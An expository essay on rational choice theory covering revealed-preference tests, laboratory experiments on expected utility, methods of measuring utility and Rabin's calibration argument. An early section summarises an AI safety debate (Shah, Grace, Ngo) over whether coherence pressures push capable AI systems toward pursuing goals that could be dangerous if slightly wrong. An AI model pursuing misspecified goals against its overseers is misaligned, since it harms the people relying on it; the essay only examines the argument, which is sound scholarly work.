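Dreier's approach is a better defence. If outcomes should be described by what the agent really cares about, we don't have to tell her what to care about, and she can still be inconsistent. Maurice is inconsistent if he never gave cowardice a thought. But nobody can show this from his choices alone, so moderate Humeans have to give up the idea that the axioms by themselves rule out any behaviour. They also have to accept that Parfit's man is rational. Anyone who finds that unbelievable has a reason to reject the claim that rationality requires only consistency, even if the problem of describing outcomes is solved.

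### Does consistency lead to the pursuit of goals?

Shah constructed his example to answer some writers on AI safety. They had argued, roughly, that a highly capable AI system won't make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards, so it will look to us as if it maximises expected utility. They concluded that it will pursue goals, and that it will be dangerous if those goals are even slightly wrong. Shah objected to the step from maximising utility to pursuing goals, because the twitching robot also maximises a utility function but pursues no goals. He thought that people probably would build AI systems that pursue goals, but that we would know this from facts about the people rather than from a theorem.

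Shah showed that consistency doesn't logically imply the pursuit of goals, but Grace replies that consistency could still make that pursuit more likely. Grace also argues that behaviour an observer can make sense of may still be inconsistent, given what is going on inside the agent.

Her example is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week for less than it first got for $5. Some utility function makes this sequence of purchases ideal. But if the program is actually driven by preferences for gym membership, better memberships and money, and weighs these differently from one offer to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards. It then has a reason to change, and its makers have a reason to change it if they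 can.

Grace expects such changes to produce agents that pursue goals more effectively. If an agent is indifferent between a red ball and anything from ten to fifteen blue ones, it will probably settle on a fixed rate, such as twelve blue balls for a red one, rather than come to value some exact sequence of trades. It then stops working against itself, so it pushes harder in one direction.

She concludes only that there is some pressure on advanced AI to pursue goals, not that it will. She points out that humans still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years, so the pressure can't be overwhelming, and that an agent with nothing like preferences might not be subject to it at all.

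Ngo objects that we don't yet know what this claim means. If we define maximising expected utility by behaviour, it excludes no behaviour, as Shah showed. Grace appeals to preferences inside the agent, but she suggests that a preference is something that tends to produce actions favouring some outcomes over others in a range of circumstances. This again defines preferences by behaviour, so we still have to decide which outcomes to distinguish.

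Grace has a partial answer. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there, and the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but we would expect only the second to drive off eventually. So facts about what is inside affect what happens next, even if nobody has a general definition of them. Still, Ngo's objection shows that the size and direction of Grace's force are guesses.

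The theory's force is easiest to see when somebody else has already chosen the outcomes. If engineers reward an agent for the money it has left at the end of the day, they will soon train it out of paying $150 to go round in a circle, even though the trip maximizes some utility function over histories. The trip is a waste because of the engineers' scoring rule. If they had rewarded the agent for the distance it travelled, the same training could have taught it to keep going round.

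## How a finite record of choices is tested for consistency

The axioms apply to all of the infinitely many pairs of lotteries or acts, but an observer sees only a few choices. No finite number of choices can violate some of the axioms, such as continuity. Economists therefore ask only whether someone with a utility function could have made the observed choices. They can answer this exactly for shoppers who face known prices.

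Lena buys rice and beans on two days.

| | Price of rice per kg | Price of beans per kg | What she buys | Cost | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | €1 | €2 | 2 kg rice, 4 kg beans | €10 | €8 |
| Tuesday | €2 | €1 | 4 kg rice, 2 kg beans | €10 | €8 |

On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's basket and spent the remaining €2 on more rice and beans. If she always likes having more of both, she must prefer Monday's basket to Tuesday's. By the same reasoning, her purchase on Tuesday shows the opposite preference. A utility function that increases with the amounts of rice and beans would have to give each basket a higher number than the other, so no such function fits both purchases.

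This verdict depends on assuming that beans on Monday and beans on Tuesday are the same good, and that more is better. Without the second assumption, a utility function that gave every basket the same number would fit any record.

### From Samuelson's rule to Afriat's theorem

Paul Samuelson introduced this kind of reasoning in 1938, hoping to rid economics of utility, which many economists thought nobody could measure. His rule, the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, forbids direct conflicts between two baskets, such as Lena's. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1950 that if we also forbid longer cycles, we get everything utility theory implies about demand. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite set of purchases. Lukas Beck observes in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (2024) that work meant to eliminate utility ended up supplying the tools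 for deriving it from choices.

Afriat's test uses the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*. If a shopper bought basket A when basket B cost no more, the purchase reveals that A is at least as good as B to the shopper, and if B cost less, that A is better. These comparisons can form chains, so that A is at least as good as B, B as C, and so on. The axiom forbids any chain that returns to its starting basket and includes at least one "better". A chain that returns without a "better" is allowed, because the shopper might be indifferent between all the baskets in it.

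By Afriat's theorem, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state it, a record satisfies this axiom if and only if some continuous and increasing utility function could have generated it. There is also an equivalent condition that a computer can check. For each purchase t, we look for a number uₜ, the utility of the basket, and a positive number λₜ, roughly the utility of an extra euro that day. For every pair of purchases s and t, these must satisfy

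uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of basket s at the prices of purchase t − amount spent on purchase t).

For Lena, this requires u(Tuesday) ≤ u(Monday) − 2λ(Monday) and u(Monday) ≤ u(Tuesday) − 2λ(Tuesday). Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2 × [λ(Monday) + λ(Tuesday)], which is impossible when both λs are positive.

### Passing without revealing a utility function

Suppose Lena had bought the baskets the other way round, with 4 kg of rice and 2 kg of beans on Monday and 2 kg of rice and 4 kg of beans on Tuesday. Each day she would have spent €8, and the other basket would have cost €10. She couldn't have bought the other basket for what she spent, so her purchases don't reveal which she prefers, and she passes the test.

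One utility function that fits these purchases multiplies the kilograms of rice by the kilograms of beans. Another comes from Afriat's inequalities, with both u values set to 8 and both λ values set to 1. It assigns each basket the smaller of its cost at Monday's prices and its cost at Tuesday's prices.

| Basket | Rice × beans | Smaller of the two costs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 kg rice, 2 kg beans | 8 | 8 |
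| 2 kg rice, 4 kg beans | 8 | 8 |
| 3 kg rice, 3 kg beans | 9 | 9 |
| 1 kg rice, 8 kg beans | 8 | 10 |

Under either function, Lena could not have done better with €8 on either day. But the first function ranks the third basket above the fourth, while the second ranks it below. Passing the test therefore proves that some utility function fits her choices, but not which one is hers. More purchases would narrow the range, but Andrews notes that if any utility function of this kind fits a finite set of purchases, so does a concave one, under which a mixture of two equally good baskets is at least as good as either. We could therefore never discover from such purchases that Lena preferred extremes to mixtures.

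### Measuring how badly someone fails

People who make many choices nearly always fail the exact test, so economists also measure how badly they fail. The usual measure is Afriat's *critical cost-efficiency index*. We choose a fraction e and count a basket as a rejected alternative only if it cost at most e times what the shopper spent. The index is the upper limit of the values of e for which no forbidden cycles remain.

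In Lena's original record, each rejected basket cost 80% of what she spent. Above e = 0.8, both comparisons count and she contradicts herself. At 0.8 they become ties, which the axiom allows, so her index is 0.8. On the usual interpretation, she wasted up to 20% of her money. If Tuesday's basket had cost €9 on Monday instead of €8, her index would have been 0.9, because removing one comparison is enough to break a cycle.

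The index can miss a failure. Suppose rice and beans both cost €1 per kg on Wednesday, and Lena buys 4 kg of rice and 2 kg of beans, although 2 kg of rice and 4 kg of beans would also have cost €6. This conflicts with her original purchase on Monday. But at any e below 1, Wednesday's comparison no longer counts, so those two purchases have an index of 1. Andrews proves that this problem almost never arises if the experimenter draws prices at random from a continuous range. Other indices measure how much money a trader could extract from the shopper's inconsistencies. They detect Lena's failure, but they can jump when a basket changes only slightly.

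The index also depends on the worst conflict in the record, so one careless purchase among fifty can lower it a lot.

### Whether choices can reveal preferences at all

People's choices reflect their beliefs as well as their preferences. Romeo's decision to drink poison misleads anyone who doesn't know that he thinks Juliet is dead, and Lena's purchases wouldn't show conflicting preferences if she hadn't noticed on Tuesday that beans had become cheaper. The philosopher Daniel Hausman bases a general objection on this dependence on belief in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), where he argues that the notion of revealed preference is unclear and that economists should abandon it. He thinks they confused the reasonable demand that theories be testable with a demand that theories not mention anything unobservable. The difficulty is especially clear in game theory, because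 a player's best move depends on what she expects the others to do.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma nevertheless defends revealed preference. Her *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) argues for what she calls "limited mentalism", the view that economists must refer to an agent's beliefs to describe the agent's options but can still treat preferences as patterns of choice. Beck sets out her two conditions for describing an option. The description must fit what the agent believes about the option, and it must include any feature that would change the agent's choice if believed present or absent. Romeo's options were therefore death and life without Juliet, not death and elopement. Someone who usually drinks coffee but has tea before important meetings has options such as "coffee before a meeting" and "coffee on a quiet day".

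Beck objects that the second condition relies on the motives Thoma meant to leave out and merely renames them. The obvious reason for the description to mention the meeting but not, say, the colour of the cup is that the drinker cares about staying calm and doesn't care about the cup.

Thoma can answer that we could vary the meetings and the cups and see which changes the choice, without asking why. In *Reply to Hausman* (2023), she recommends describing options only as finely as we need to capture someone's choices in the setting we are studying. We can then investigate which mental states explain the pattern. She expects these states, such as a liking for the taste of coffee, to be simpler than the preferences in the model.

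This works for summarising choices in a setting we have already explored, but it is less useful for predicting choices outside that setting. If we had watched the drinker only on quiet days, "always prefers coffee" would fit every choice we saw but fail on the morning of a meeting. We might have expected this if we had known what the drinker cared about.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to about tests of consistency, because both accept that we need to know what the agent believes about her options. An experimenter can largely ensure this by showing her the prices and probabilities on a screen. With purchases from real shops, a failed test could mean that her preferences are inconsistent, that she didn't notice a price, or that her tastes changed between purchases.

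### What expected utility adds

A shopper can pass Afriat's test without maximising *expected* utility. Suppose an experimenter gives Vera tokens to spend on two kinds of ticket. Rain tickets pay €1 each if it rains tomorrow, and dry tickets pay €1 each if it doesn't. Unspent tokens are worthless.

| | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | What she buys | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1 token | 2 tokens | 2 rain, 3 dry | 8 tokens |
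| Round 2 | 2 tokens | 1 token | 8 rain, 6 dry | 22 tokens |

Her second purchase would have cost 20 tokens in round 1, when she had only 8, so her choices form no cycle and her efficiency index is 1. But in round 1 she could have bought 3 rain tickets and 2 dry ones for 7 tokens. That would have paid the same two sums with the weather reversed and left her a token. Since she preferred the larger sum in dry weather, she must think dry weather more likely than rain. In round 2 she could have reversed her purchase for 20 tokens, so she must think rain more likely. If her beliefs stayed the same and a euro is worth the same to her in any weather, no combination of probabilities and utilities fits both choices.

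In *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2023), Echenique, Imai and Saito use a similar pair of choices to argue that the efficiency index is the wrong measure for expected utility. The index repairs conflicts by shrinking budgets. Vera's problem is how her purchases respond to relative prices, and shrinking her budgets doesn't change relative prices.

Federico Echenique and Kota Saito had published an exact test in 2015, and Andrews gives a compact statement of it. We pair up amounts from the record so that the first amount in each pair is larger than the second. Each state of the world must occur as often among the first amounts as among the second, and so must each round. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the prices of the first amounts, and q₁, q₂ and so on those of the second, then for every such list of pairs

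(p₁/q₁) × (p₂/q₂) × … × (pₙ/qₙ) ≤ 1.

Once we balance out beliefs and budgets, people should not hold larger amounts where prices are higher. We can pair Vera's 3 dry tickets with her 2 rain tickets from round 1, and her 8 rain tickets with her 6 dry tickets from round 2. The product of the price ratios is 2/1 × 2/1 = 4, which is more than 1, so she fails the test.

The reason for the balancing is that someone who maximises expected utility buys tickets for a state until

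probability of the state × utility of one more euro there = price × utility of one more token.

We can solve this for each price and substitute the results into the product. Each state's probability then appears equally often in the numerator and the denominator, as does each round's utility of a token, so they all cancel. This leaves a product of ratios, each of which is the utility of an extra euro at a larger amount divided by the utility of an extra euro at a smaller amount. If extra money matters less the more one has, none of these ratios is above 1.

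Echenique and Saito proved that choices pass this test exactly when they fit some probabilities, all above zero, and some increasing, concave utility function. Concavity means that the agent never seeks risk. It added no restriction in Afriat's theorem, but it does here, so an agent who seeks risk could fail the test despite maximising expected utility.

Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017), in *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty*, avoid this restriction for cases where the probabilities are known. A single choice from a budget implies infinitely many comparisons, but they prove that checking a finite number is enough. In their example, someone facing two states chooses payments of (2, 5), (6, 1) and (4, 3) from three budgets. Together with zero, the amounts in these choices are the whole numbers from 0 to 6, which form a grid of 49 possible pairs. If we can find increasing utilities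 for these seven amounts that make each choice at least as good as every grid pair affordable in its budget, then some utility function also fits the choices from the full budgets. Roughly, this works because we can round any other affordable pair down to one on the grid, and if the utility function is almost flat between the seven amounts, rounding barely changes the utility.

The utilities 0, 1, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9 work in the example. Utility rises by one unit from 0 to 1 and by three units from 1 to 2, so this function isn't concave.

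### Tests that almost anyone would pass

Lena's two shopping days are a weak test. Suppose someone spent €10 each day and picked the amounts at random, with every point on the budget line equally likely. Monday's basket would cost less than €10 at Tuesday's prices only if it contained less than 3⅓ kg of rice, which has a probability of 1/3. The probability that Tuesday's basket would cost less than €10 at Monday's prices is also 1/3. The purchases conflict only if both happen, so the random shopper would fail only one time in nine. If prices had stayed the same and only the budget had changed, nobody who spent the whole budget could have failed.

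A test's *power* is the probability that it catches behaviour that doesn't fit the theory. In 1987, Stephen Bronars proposed measuring it with random shoppers like this one. Power is higher when budgets cross and when there are more choices, since 50 choices form 1,225 pairs that could conflict. The economist Reinhard Selten suggested subtracting the random shoppers' pass rate from real people's. If 95% of people passed Lena's test, the difference would be only about 6 percentage points, because 89% of random shoppers would pass too.

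Power also depends on the kind of random behaviour we compare people with. Polisson and colleagues studied an earlier experiment with two assets and 50 choices per person. With an efficiency threshold of 0.9, more than 80% of subjects passed Afriat's test, and more than half of those also fitted expected utility. A random record that passed Afriat's test had almost no chance of also fitting expected utility, so the result looked like strong support for the theory.

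The test looks weaker if the simulated subjects avoid plainly bad gambles but otherwise choose at random. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025), in *Ever Since Allais*, found that more than 80% of such subjects scored above 0.9 for consistency with expected utility when there were two assets, compared with just over 20% when there were three.

### Three assets, fifty choices and three scores

Dembo and colleagues ran their experiment with three assets and three equally likely states. Each asset paid one token in one of the states. The 168 subjects, undergraduates at two Californian universities, made 50 choices each. For every choice, the computer drew new prices at random and displayed the budget as a three-dimensional graph, on which the subject clicked to choose a combination of assets. At the end, the computer picked one round at random and paid the subject for it in dollars.

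The researchers calculated three efficiency scores for each subject, using increasingly strict standards:

- The first score asks only for some increasing utility function, as in Afriat's theorem.
- The second also excludes dominated choices. One gamble dominates another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every amount, and a better chance of reaching some. Because the states were equally likely, a subject who bought fewer units of a cheaper asset than of a dearer one made a dominated choice. Swapping the two amounts would have given the same chances for fewer tokens.
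- The third asks for expected utility, and the researchers calculated it with a version of the grid method. It does not assume that subjects avoid risk.

A subject's score can only stay the same or fall from one standard to the next.

| | Perfect score | Score above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Some increasing utility function | 16.1% | 63.1% |
| Also no dominated choices | 0% | 28.0% |
| Expected utility | 0% | 16.1% |

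At the 0.95 threshold, 72% of the subjects failed the second standard, while only 12% passed it but failed the third. The average score on the second standard was 0.875, which is 0.125 short of perfect. Requiring expected utility, the third standard, lowered the average by only another 0.023, to 0.852. For 85.1% of subjects, the shortfall on the second standard was larger than the further drop on the third. When the researchers repeatedly recalculated the scores from random halves of each subject's choices, the difference between these two amounts was statistically significant for 84.5% of subjects.

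Most attempts to repair expected-utility theory since Allais have dropped independence and kept the other axioms. These results suggest that, for budgets like these, independence is not the main problem. Rank-dependent theories such as Buchak's also exclude dominated choices, so they can't fit the choices of subjects who failed the second standard. Dembo and colleagues cite a related analysis of the same choices, in which expected utility captured 85.1% of the predictable variation in behaviour and its rivals captured 85.2%.

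Dropping transitivity wouldn't help much to explain these failures either. All 141 subjects who failed Afriat's test had at least one direct conflict between two combinations, like Lena's. Someone with circular preferences can produce a longer cycle, but if she can rank any two options, she still shouldn't choose each over the other. Incomplete preferences or simple mistakes could explain such a conflict.

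The comparison of gaps has a weakness because all three scores use the same index, so large violations can hide smaller ones. If a subject's dominated choices already require us to shrink her budgets to 87%, a violation of independence that would disappear at 90% adds nothing to the second gap. Dembo and colleagues partly address this with simulated subjects who had similar second scores but otherwise chose at random. The simulated subjects had lower expected-utility scores than the real ones. Among those with second scores above 0.95, the first gap was larger for 65.5% of the real subjects and only 4.2% of the simulated ones. So the small second gap isn't just a product of the index, at least for people who rarely made dominated choices.

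Echenique and colleagues measure how far subjects would have to misjudge prices, or equivalently beliefs or the value of extra money, for their choices to fit expected utility. Vera's choices, for example, could fit if she misjudged the relative price by a factor of two in each round. In three experiments, each with more than 1,000 people, they found many subjects whose efficiency index was close to 1 but who were far from expected utility. The drop from 63.1% to 16.1% shows the same pattern. They also found that subjects who made dominated choices were typically far from expected utility, so the two studies agree about much of the gap.

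These results do not show that people's choices satisfy independence. Dembo and colleagues report a review of 81 experiments that found the Allais choices mainly when probabilities were small or when prizes were large and hypothetical. Their own experiment used three equally likely states and real payments, so it hardly tested the conditions in which independence fails most often. For most of the 956 people who chose between two assets with equally likely states, dominated and inconsistent choices again mattered more than failures of independence. Among 46 people who faced unequal probabilities, the two kinds of failure mattered about equally.

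The kind of failure matters to anyone who wants to help people choose better. One subject in the experiment often bought equal amounts of two assets even when their prices differed. Her choices didn't fit expected utility, but they fitted a rank-dependent theory, so an adviser would need an argument for the independence axiom before correcting her. Another subject sometimes bought less of the cheaper asset than of the more expensive one. An adviser could point out that this subject could have had the same chances of the same payoffs for fewer tokens.

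## How utility functions are measured in people

If a shopper's purchases pass a consistency test, many utility functions fit them. To find out which one describes a person, economists and psychologists ask that person about particular gambles and calculate utilities from the answers.

In 1948, the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage tried to work out the general shape of the utility function from everyday behaviour. Many people buy both insurance and lottery tickets, although insurers and lotteries take in more than they pay out. Bernoulli's logarithmic function can explain why people buy insurance but not why they buy lottery tickets. Friedman and Savage showed that a single utility function can explain both.

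Suppose Pia has €20,000 in assets, including a €10,000 boat that she has a 5% chance of losing. Insuring the boat costs €600. She can also pay €100 for a ticket with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning €80,000.

| Pia's total wealth | Utility |
|---|---|
| €10,000 (boat lost, no insurance) | 0 |
| €19,400 (insured) | 9.6 |
| €19,900 (ticket bought, no prize) | 9.95 |
| €20,000 | 10 |
| €99,900 (ticket bought, prize won) | 70 |

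Without insurance her expected utility is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, so she insures. If she buys only the ticket, her expected utility is 0.999 × 9.95 + 0.001 × 70 = 10.01, so she also prefers buying the ticket to doing nothing. Each extra €1,000 adds less utility than the last until she reaches about €20,000, and more after that, so her utility curve is concave at first and then convex. Friedman and Savage added another concave stretch for the very rich.

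The economist Harry Markowitz objected in 1952 that someone in the middle of the convex stretch should welcome large fair bets, but few people at any income do. He proposed that the curve changes shape at a person's current wealth.

Many different utility curves are consistent with two purchases. Friedman and Savage also suggested a stricter test, which Moscati illustrates with numbers in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*. If $500 has utility 0 and $1,000 has utility 1, then $600 has utility 0.6 for someone who finds it as good as a 60% chance of $1,000, with $500 otherwise. If she also finds $1,000 as good as a 20% chance of $10,000, with $500 otherwise, then $10,000 has utility 1/0.2 = 5. A 12% chance of $10,000, with $500 otherwise, therefore has an expected utility of 0.12 × 5 = 0.6, so she must find it as good as $600 if she is maximising expected utility.

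### Poker dice for five cents

*Economics versus psychology* (Schilirò, 2017) uses Friedman and Savage's article to show how the theory of choice separated economics from psychology. But the first people to try Friedman and Savage's test were Frederick Mosteller, a statistician who had moved into experimental psychology at Harvard, and Philip Nogee, a doctoral student in psychology there. They ran their experiment in 1949 and published it in 1951.

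Their subjects were ten Harvard undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen, who each received $1 to play with at every session. The experimenters showed a hand of poker dice, such as a pair of sixes, and the sum of money offered for beating it. A subject, who knew the odds, could pass or bet 5¢ that he would beat the hand by rolling five dice.

Mosteller and Nogee gave no change in money utility 0 and the loss of 5¢ utility −1. If a subject is indifferent between passing and a chance p of winning a sum M, then

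p × u(M) − (1 − p) = 0, so u(M) = (1 − p)/p.

A hand that he has a 1 in 6 chance of beating can therefore be used to find the sum with utility 5. That sum is 25¢ for someone who cares only about his average winnings, but a more cautious subject would want more.

People rarely say that they are indifferent, and they don't always give the same answer twice. Mosteller and Nogee adapted a method from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who had studied how people compare the brightness of lights. They offered each gamble many times and counted a subject as indifferent if he accepted it half the time. This gave them seven points on each person's utility curve, with utilities from 0.5 to 101.

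Mosteller and Nogee could draw a utility curve for everyone except one student, whose answers were too erratic. The students' curves tended to be concave and the guardsmen's convex. The Harvard Crimson reported in 1950 that the students insisted on fair odds, while the guardsmen would bet at worse ones. Mosteller and Nogee then used the curves to predict which more complicated bets each person would accept. They wrote that the predictions were "not so good as might be hoped, but their general direction is correct".

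The guardsmen's curves might also reflect how they perceived the odds. Mosteller and Nogee assumed that their subjects took the stated odds at face value, including odds of 1 to 101, but psychologists already had evidence that bettors overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones. Ward Edwards, another of Mosteller's students, pointed out that if we don't know how a subject perceives the odds, each answer depends on two unknowns. A guardsman who accepts a poor bet might value the prize highly or overestimate his chances. He might also enjoy gambling itself.

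In 1954 the philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel tried to remove the problem in an experiment with nineteen Stanford students. Like Ramsey, they looked for an event that each subject considered as likely to happen as not, and used only gambles on that event. Both groups of experimenters concluded that utility is measurable and that expected-utility theory had done reasonably well.

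### Two ways to ask

Carla took part in a *standard gamble* when she named the chance of Cardiff that made a lottery as good as Bangkok. That chance was her utility for Bangkok. In 1996, Wakker and Deneffe's *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* proposed an alternative, the *trade-off method*, which doesn't require the experimenter to know any probabilities. Wakker and Deneffe tried both methods on people who were asked to imagine that they had one of two diseases, didn't know which, and had to choose an operation.

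| | Survival with disease 1 | Survival with disease 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual operation | 5 years | 6 years |
| New operation | 2 years | ? |

Each subject filled in the number of years that would make the operations equally good. The average answer was 11.3 years. The experimenters then replaced the 6 years in the top row with the subject's answer and asked again. The next three answers averaged 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years.

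Take a subject who gives exactly these answers, and let q be her probability of having disease 2. Her first answer implies that

q × [u(11.3) − u(6)] = (1 − q) × [u(5) − u(2)].

Her second answer implies the same equation with u(17.0) − u(11.3) in the first bracket. The right-hand side hasn't changed, so the two gaps in utility must be equal, whatever q is. Her later answers add more gaps of the same size. If 6 years has utility 0 and 31.5 years has utility 1, the lifespans in between have utilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The steps between lifespans grow from 5.3 years to 8.4, so extra years matter less to her the more she already has.

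Twenty of the subjects also completed a standard gamble task. For each intermediate lifespan in their own chains, they said what chance of living the longest lifespan, with 6 years otherwise, would be as good as living the intermediate one for certain.

| Average lifespan offered for certain | Utility from the trade-off method | Average chance named in the standard gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3 years | 0.25 | 0.535 |
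| 17.0 years | 0.50 | 0.698 |
| 23.1 years | 0.75 | 0.875 |

For someone who maximises expected utility, the last two columns would be the same. But as with Carla, if a person weights chances as the rank-dependent theories describe, her utility is w(p), the weight she gives to the chance p that she names, rather than p itself. Other experiments suggest that people on average give a chance of 2/3 a weight of 0.51, so an experimenter who treats an answer of 2/3 as the utility will record 0.67 instead of 0.51.

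The trade-off method avoids this error. Replacing q with w(q), and 1 − q with 1 − w(q), changes both sides of the equation, but the new weights are still the same in every question. They cancel just as the probabilities did. (The longer life must always go with the same disease, since the weights can depend on which outcome is better.)

Distorted weights can't explain the whole difference, though. The same experiments suggest that people treat a chance of 1/3 roughly as 1/3, so for a lifespan with utility 0.25 they should name a chance below 1/3. The average in the table is 0.535. Wakker and Deneffe suggest that when people must answer with a probability, they pay more attention to the probabilities and dislike the risk more.

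The trade-off method has its own drawbacks. A careless first answer affects every later one. Wakker and Deneffe discarded nine of their 54 subjects because of missing or contradictory answers, and four more because no lifespan was long enough to make them indifferent in the last question. The method also can't separate beliefs from utilities for someone like Omar, who may care more about money if one party wins. We can still use it to find sums equally spaced in utility for each election result, but not to compare the size of the steps under one result with those under the other.

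### Four measurements of one curve

Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007), in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, compared four methods using sums of money. They began with a trade-off chain, in which 47 French students gave answers that produced a series of sums, rising from 5,000 francs to an average of 26,810 in six equal steps of utility. They then asked directly about strength of preference. A student whose first step went from 5,000 to 8,000 francs, for example, had to name the sum that improved on 8,000 as much as 8,000 improved on 5,000. For the last two methods, 34 of the students named sure sums that were as good as gambles, with a 1/3 chance of the better prize in one method and a 2/3 chance in the other.

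The first three methods gave curves that did not differ significantly, but the fourth, which used gambles with a 2/3 chance, did not match them. On average, students considered a 2/3 chance of the top sum, with 5,000 francs otherwise, as good as 13,329 francs for certain. By expected-utility theory, 13,329 francs should then have a utility of 0.67, but the trade-off chain gave that utility to 18,023 francs. If a 2/3 chance has a weight of only 0.51, 13,329 francs should have a utility of 0.51. This is much closer to the chain's result, which gave a utility of 0.5 to 14,244 francs. With this correction, all four methods agreed.

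This result gives some support to Harsanyi's side of the old dispute, which holds that utility gaps measure how strongly people prefer things, because the students' judgments of strength matched utilities that came from choices. But the match appeared only in group averages, and the sums were hypothetical. The trade-off questions may also have prompted students to compare strengths of preference. The agreement with the 1/3 gambles, which have a different format, makes it less likely that one mental shortcut produced all the answers.

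### Curvature and attitudes to risk

In expected-utility theory, a person's attitude to risk is just the curvature of her utility function. If the function is concave, gaining €100 adds less utility than losing €100 takes away, so she turns down a fair bet and is called *risk-averse*. With a convex function she would be risk-seeking, and with a straight line she would care only about the average payoff.

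Wakker and Deneffe's results suggest that curvature explains only part of people's caution. They also ran their experiment with money, on a different group of people. By the trade-off method, the point halfway up the utility scale lay 46% of the way along the range for years of life and 48% for money, so the two curves were similar. But the sure outcome that subjects considered as good as an even chance of the best and the worst lay 39% of the way along the range for years and 46% for money. People were more cautious about years of life, apparently because of how they handled the probabilities.

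The largest comparison between countries is the Global Preference Survey, which Armin Falk and colleagues published in 2018 and which covered 80,000 people in 76 countries. Interviewers asked each person to choose between a 50% chance of a prize and a smaller sum for certain, with the amounts adjusted to local prices. If they chose the gamble, the next question offered a larger sure sum, and otherwise a smaller one. Five of these questions placed each person at one of 32 levels of willingness to take risks. People also rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and the researchers combined the two measures.

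Attitudes varied much more within countries than between them. In most countries, women were less willing than men to take risks, and older people less willing than younger ones.

These answers don't identify utility functions, because a cautious answer could again reflect either the curvature of a person's utility function or how the person weights probabilities. The survey's choices were also hypothetical, so the survey is better evidence about how groups compare than about how anyone would act with real money.

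### What refusing a small bet commits someone to

Tom turns down a bet with an even chance of gaining $110 or losing $100. Many people would do the same, and the choice hardly seems extreme. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed what follows if Tom would refuse this bet at every level of wealth and maximises the expected utility of his total wealth using a concave utility function.

1. Refusing at wealth W means that u(W + 110) − u(W) is at most u(W) − u(W − 100). Each of the 110 dollars he could gain is therefore worth, on average, at most 10/11 as much to him as each of the 100 he could lose.
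2. Because his utility is concave, the last dollar gained is worth no more than the average dollar gained, and the last dollar lost is worth at least as much as the average dollar lost. These two dollars are $210 apart. So whenever Tom's wealth rises by $210, the value of an extra dollar falls to at most 10/11 of what it was.
3. This applies at every level of wealth, so the reductions multiply. If Tom were $2,100 richer, an extra dollar would be worth at most 39% of what it is worth to him now. If he were $10,500 richer, it would be worth less than 1%.

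We can use this to put a limit on the value of any prize. Let a dollar at Tom's present wealth be worth one unit. However much he wins, the gain is worth at most

210 × [1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …] = 210 × 11 = 2,310 units.

In the other direction, each $210 he loses hurts at least 1.1 times as much as the $210 before. Losing $1,680, which is eight such amounts, costs him at least

210 × (1 + 1.1 + … + 1.1⁷) ≈ 2,402 units.

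Tom must therefore refuse a bet with an even chance of losing $1,680 or winning any sum, however large. Rabin's more careful calculation reduces the loss to $1,000.

Even if Tom refuses the small bet only while he has less than $300,000, he would still have to refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning $12 million when he has $290,000.

Nobody has watched Tom refuse the small bet at every level of wealth, and he may insist that he would accept it if he were richer. But people with very different amounts of money turn down such bets, so it is plausible that many of them would refuse at any level of wealth. Consistency then lets us infer from a choice we can observe how someone would respond to large bets that nobody is likely to offer. Since hardly anyone would refuse those large bets, something else in the description of Tom must be wrong.

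### Gains, losses and weighted chances

One response is that Tom doesn't think about his total wealth. If his utility depends on gains and losses, he can refuse the bet whether he owns $1,000 or $1 million, without valuing his millionth dollar any less than his thousandth. Some economists regard this as a version of expected-utility theory, since the axioms don't specify what the outcomes are. Others object that it drops an assumption most users of the theory made, that the same wealth has the same utility however it is reached. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters in practice because someone could change Tom's choice by describing the same money differently.

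Another response still defines utility over total wealth but changes the weights given to outcomes. Here is how Tom's bet looks if a dollar is always worth the same to him but he follows Buchak's theory with r(p) = p², and if he instead uses ordinary probabilities but counts losses double.

| | Value of gaining $110 or losing $100 | Gain needed to balance a $100 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious weights | ¼ × 110 − ¾ × 100 = −47.5 | $300 |
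| Losses count double | ½ × 110 − ½ × 200 = −45 | $200 |

Either description explains why Tom refuses the small bet, and neither commits him to refusing absurdly good ones.

An experiment with 77 students in Rotterdam compared the explanations. When offered equal chances of gaining €11 or losing €10, 88% of the students refused. The experimenters also measured how each student weighted chances when no losses were involved, and raised the chance of winning to compensate, to 63% on average. Even then, 74% refused, so cautious weighting of chances alone doesn't explain the refusals.

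Next, the experimenters presented a bet with the same final sums in two ways. When the bet was described as a payment followed by a gamble that could lose some of it, 78% of the students refused. When the payment was included in the prizes, so that nothing looked like a loss, 62% refused. The description affected their choices, but fear of losses probably wasn't the only reason for their caution, since most still refused the second version.

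*Prospect theory*, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992, combines both changes. People compare outcomes with a *reference point*, usually what they have now. Utility is concave for gains and convex for losses, and losses count about twice as much as gains of the same size, which is known as *loss aversion*. People also overweight small chances and underweight large ones. For a gain x with probability p and a loss y otherwise, the value is

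w⁺(p) × u(x) + w⁻(1 − p) × λ × u(y),

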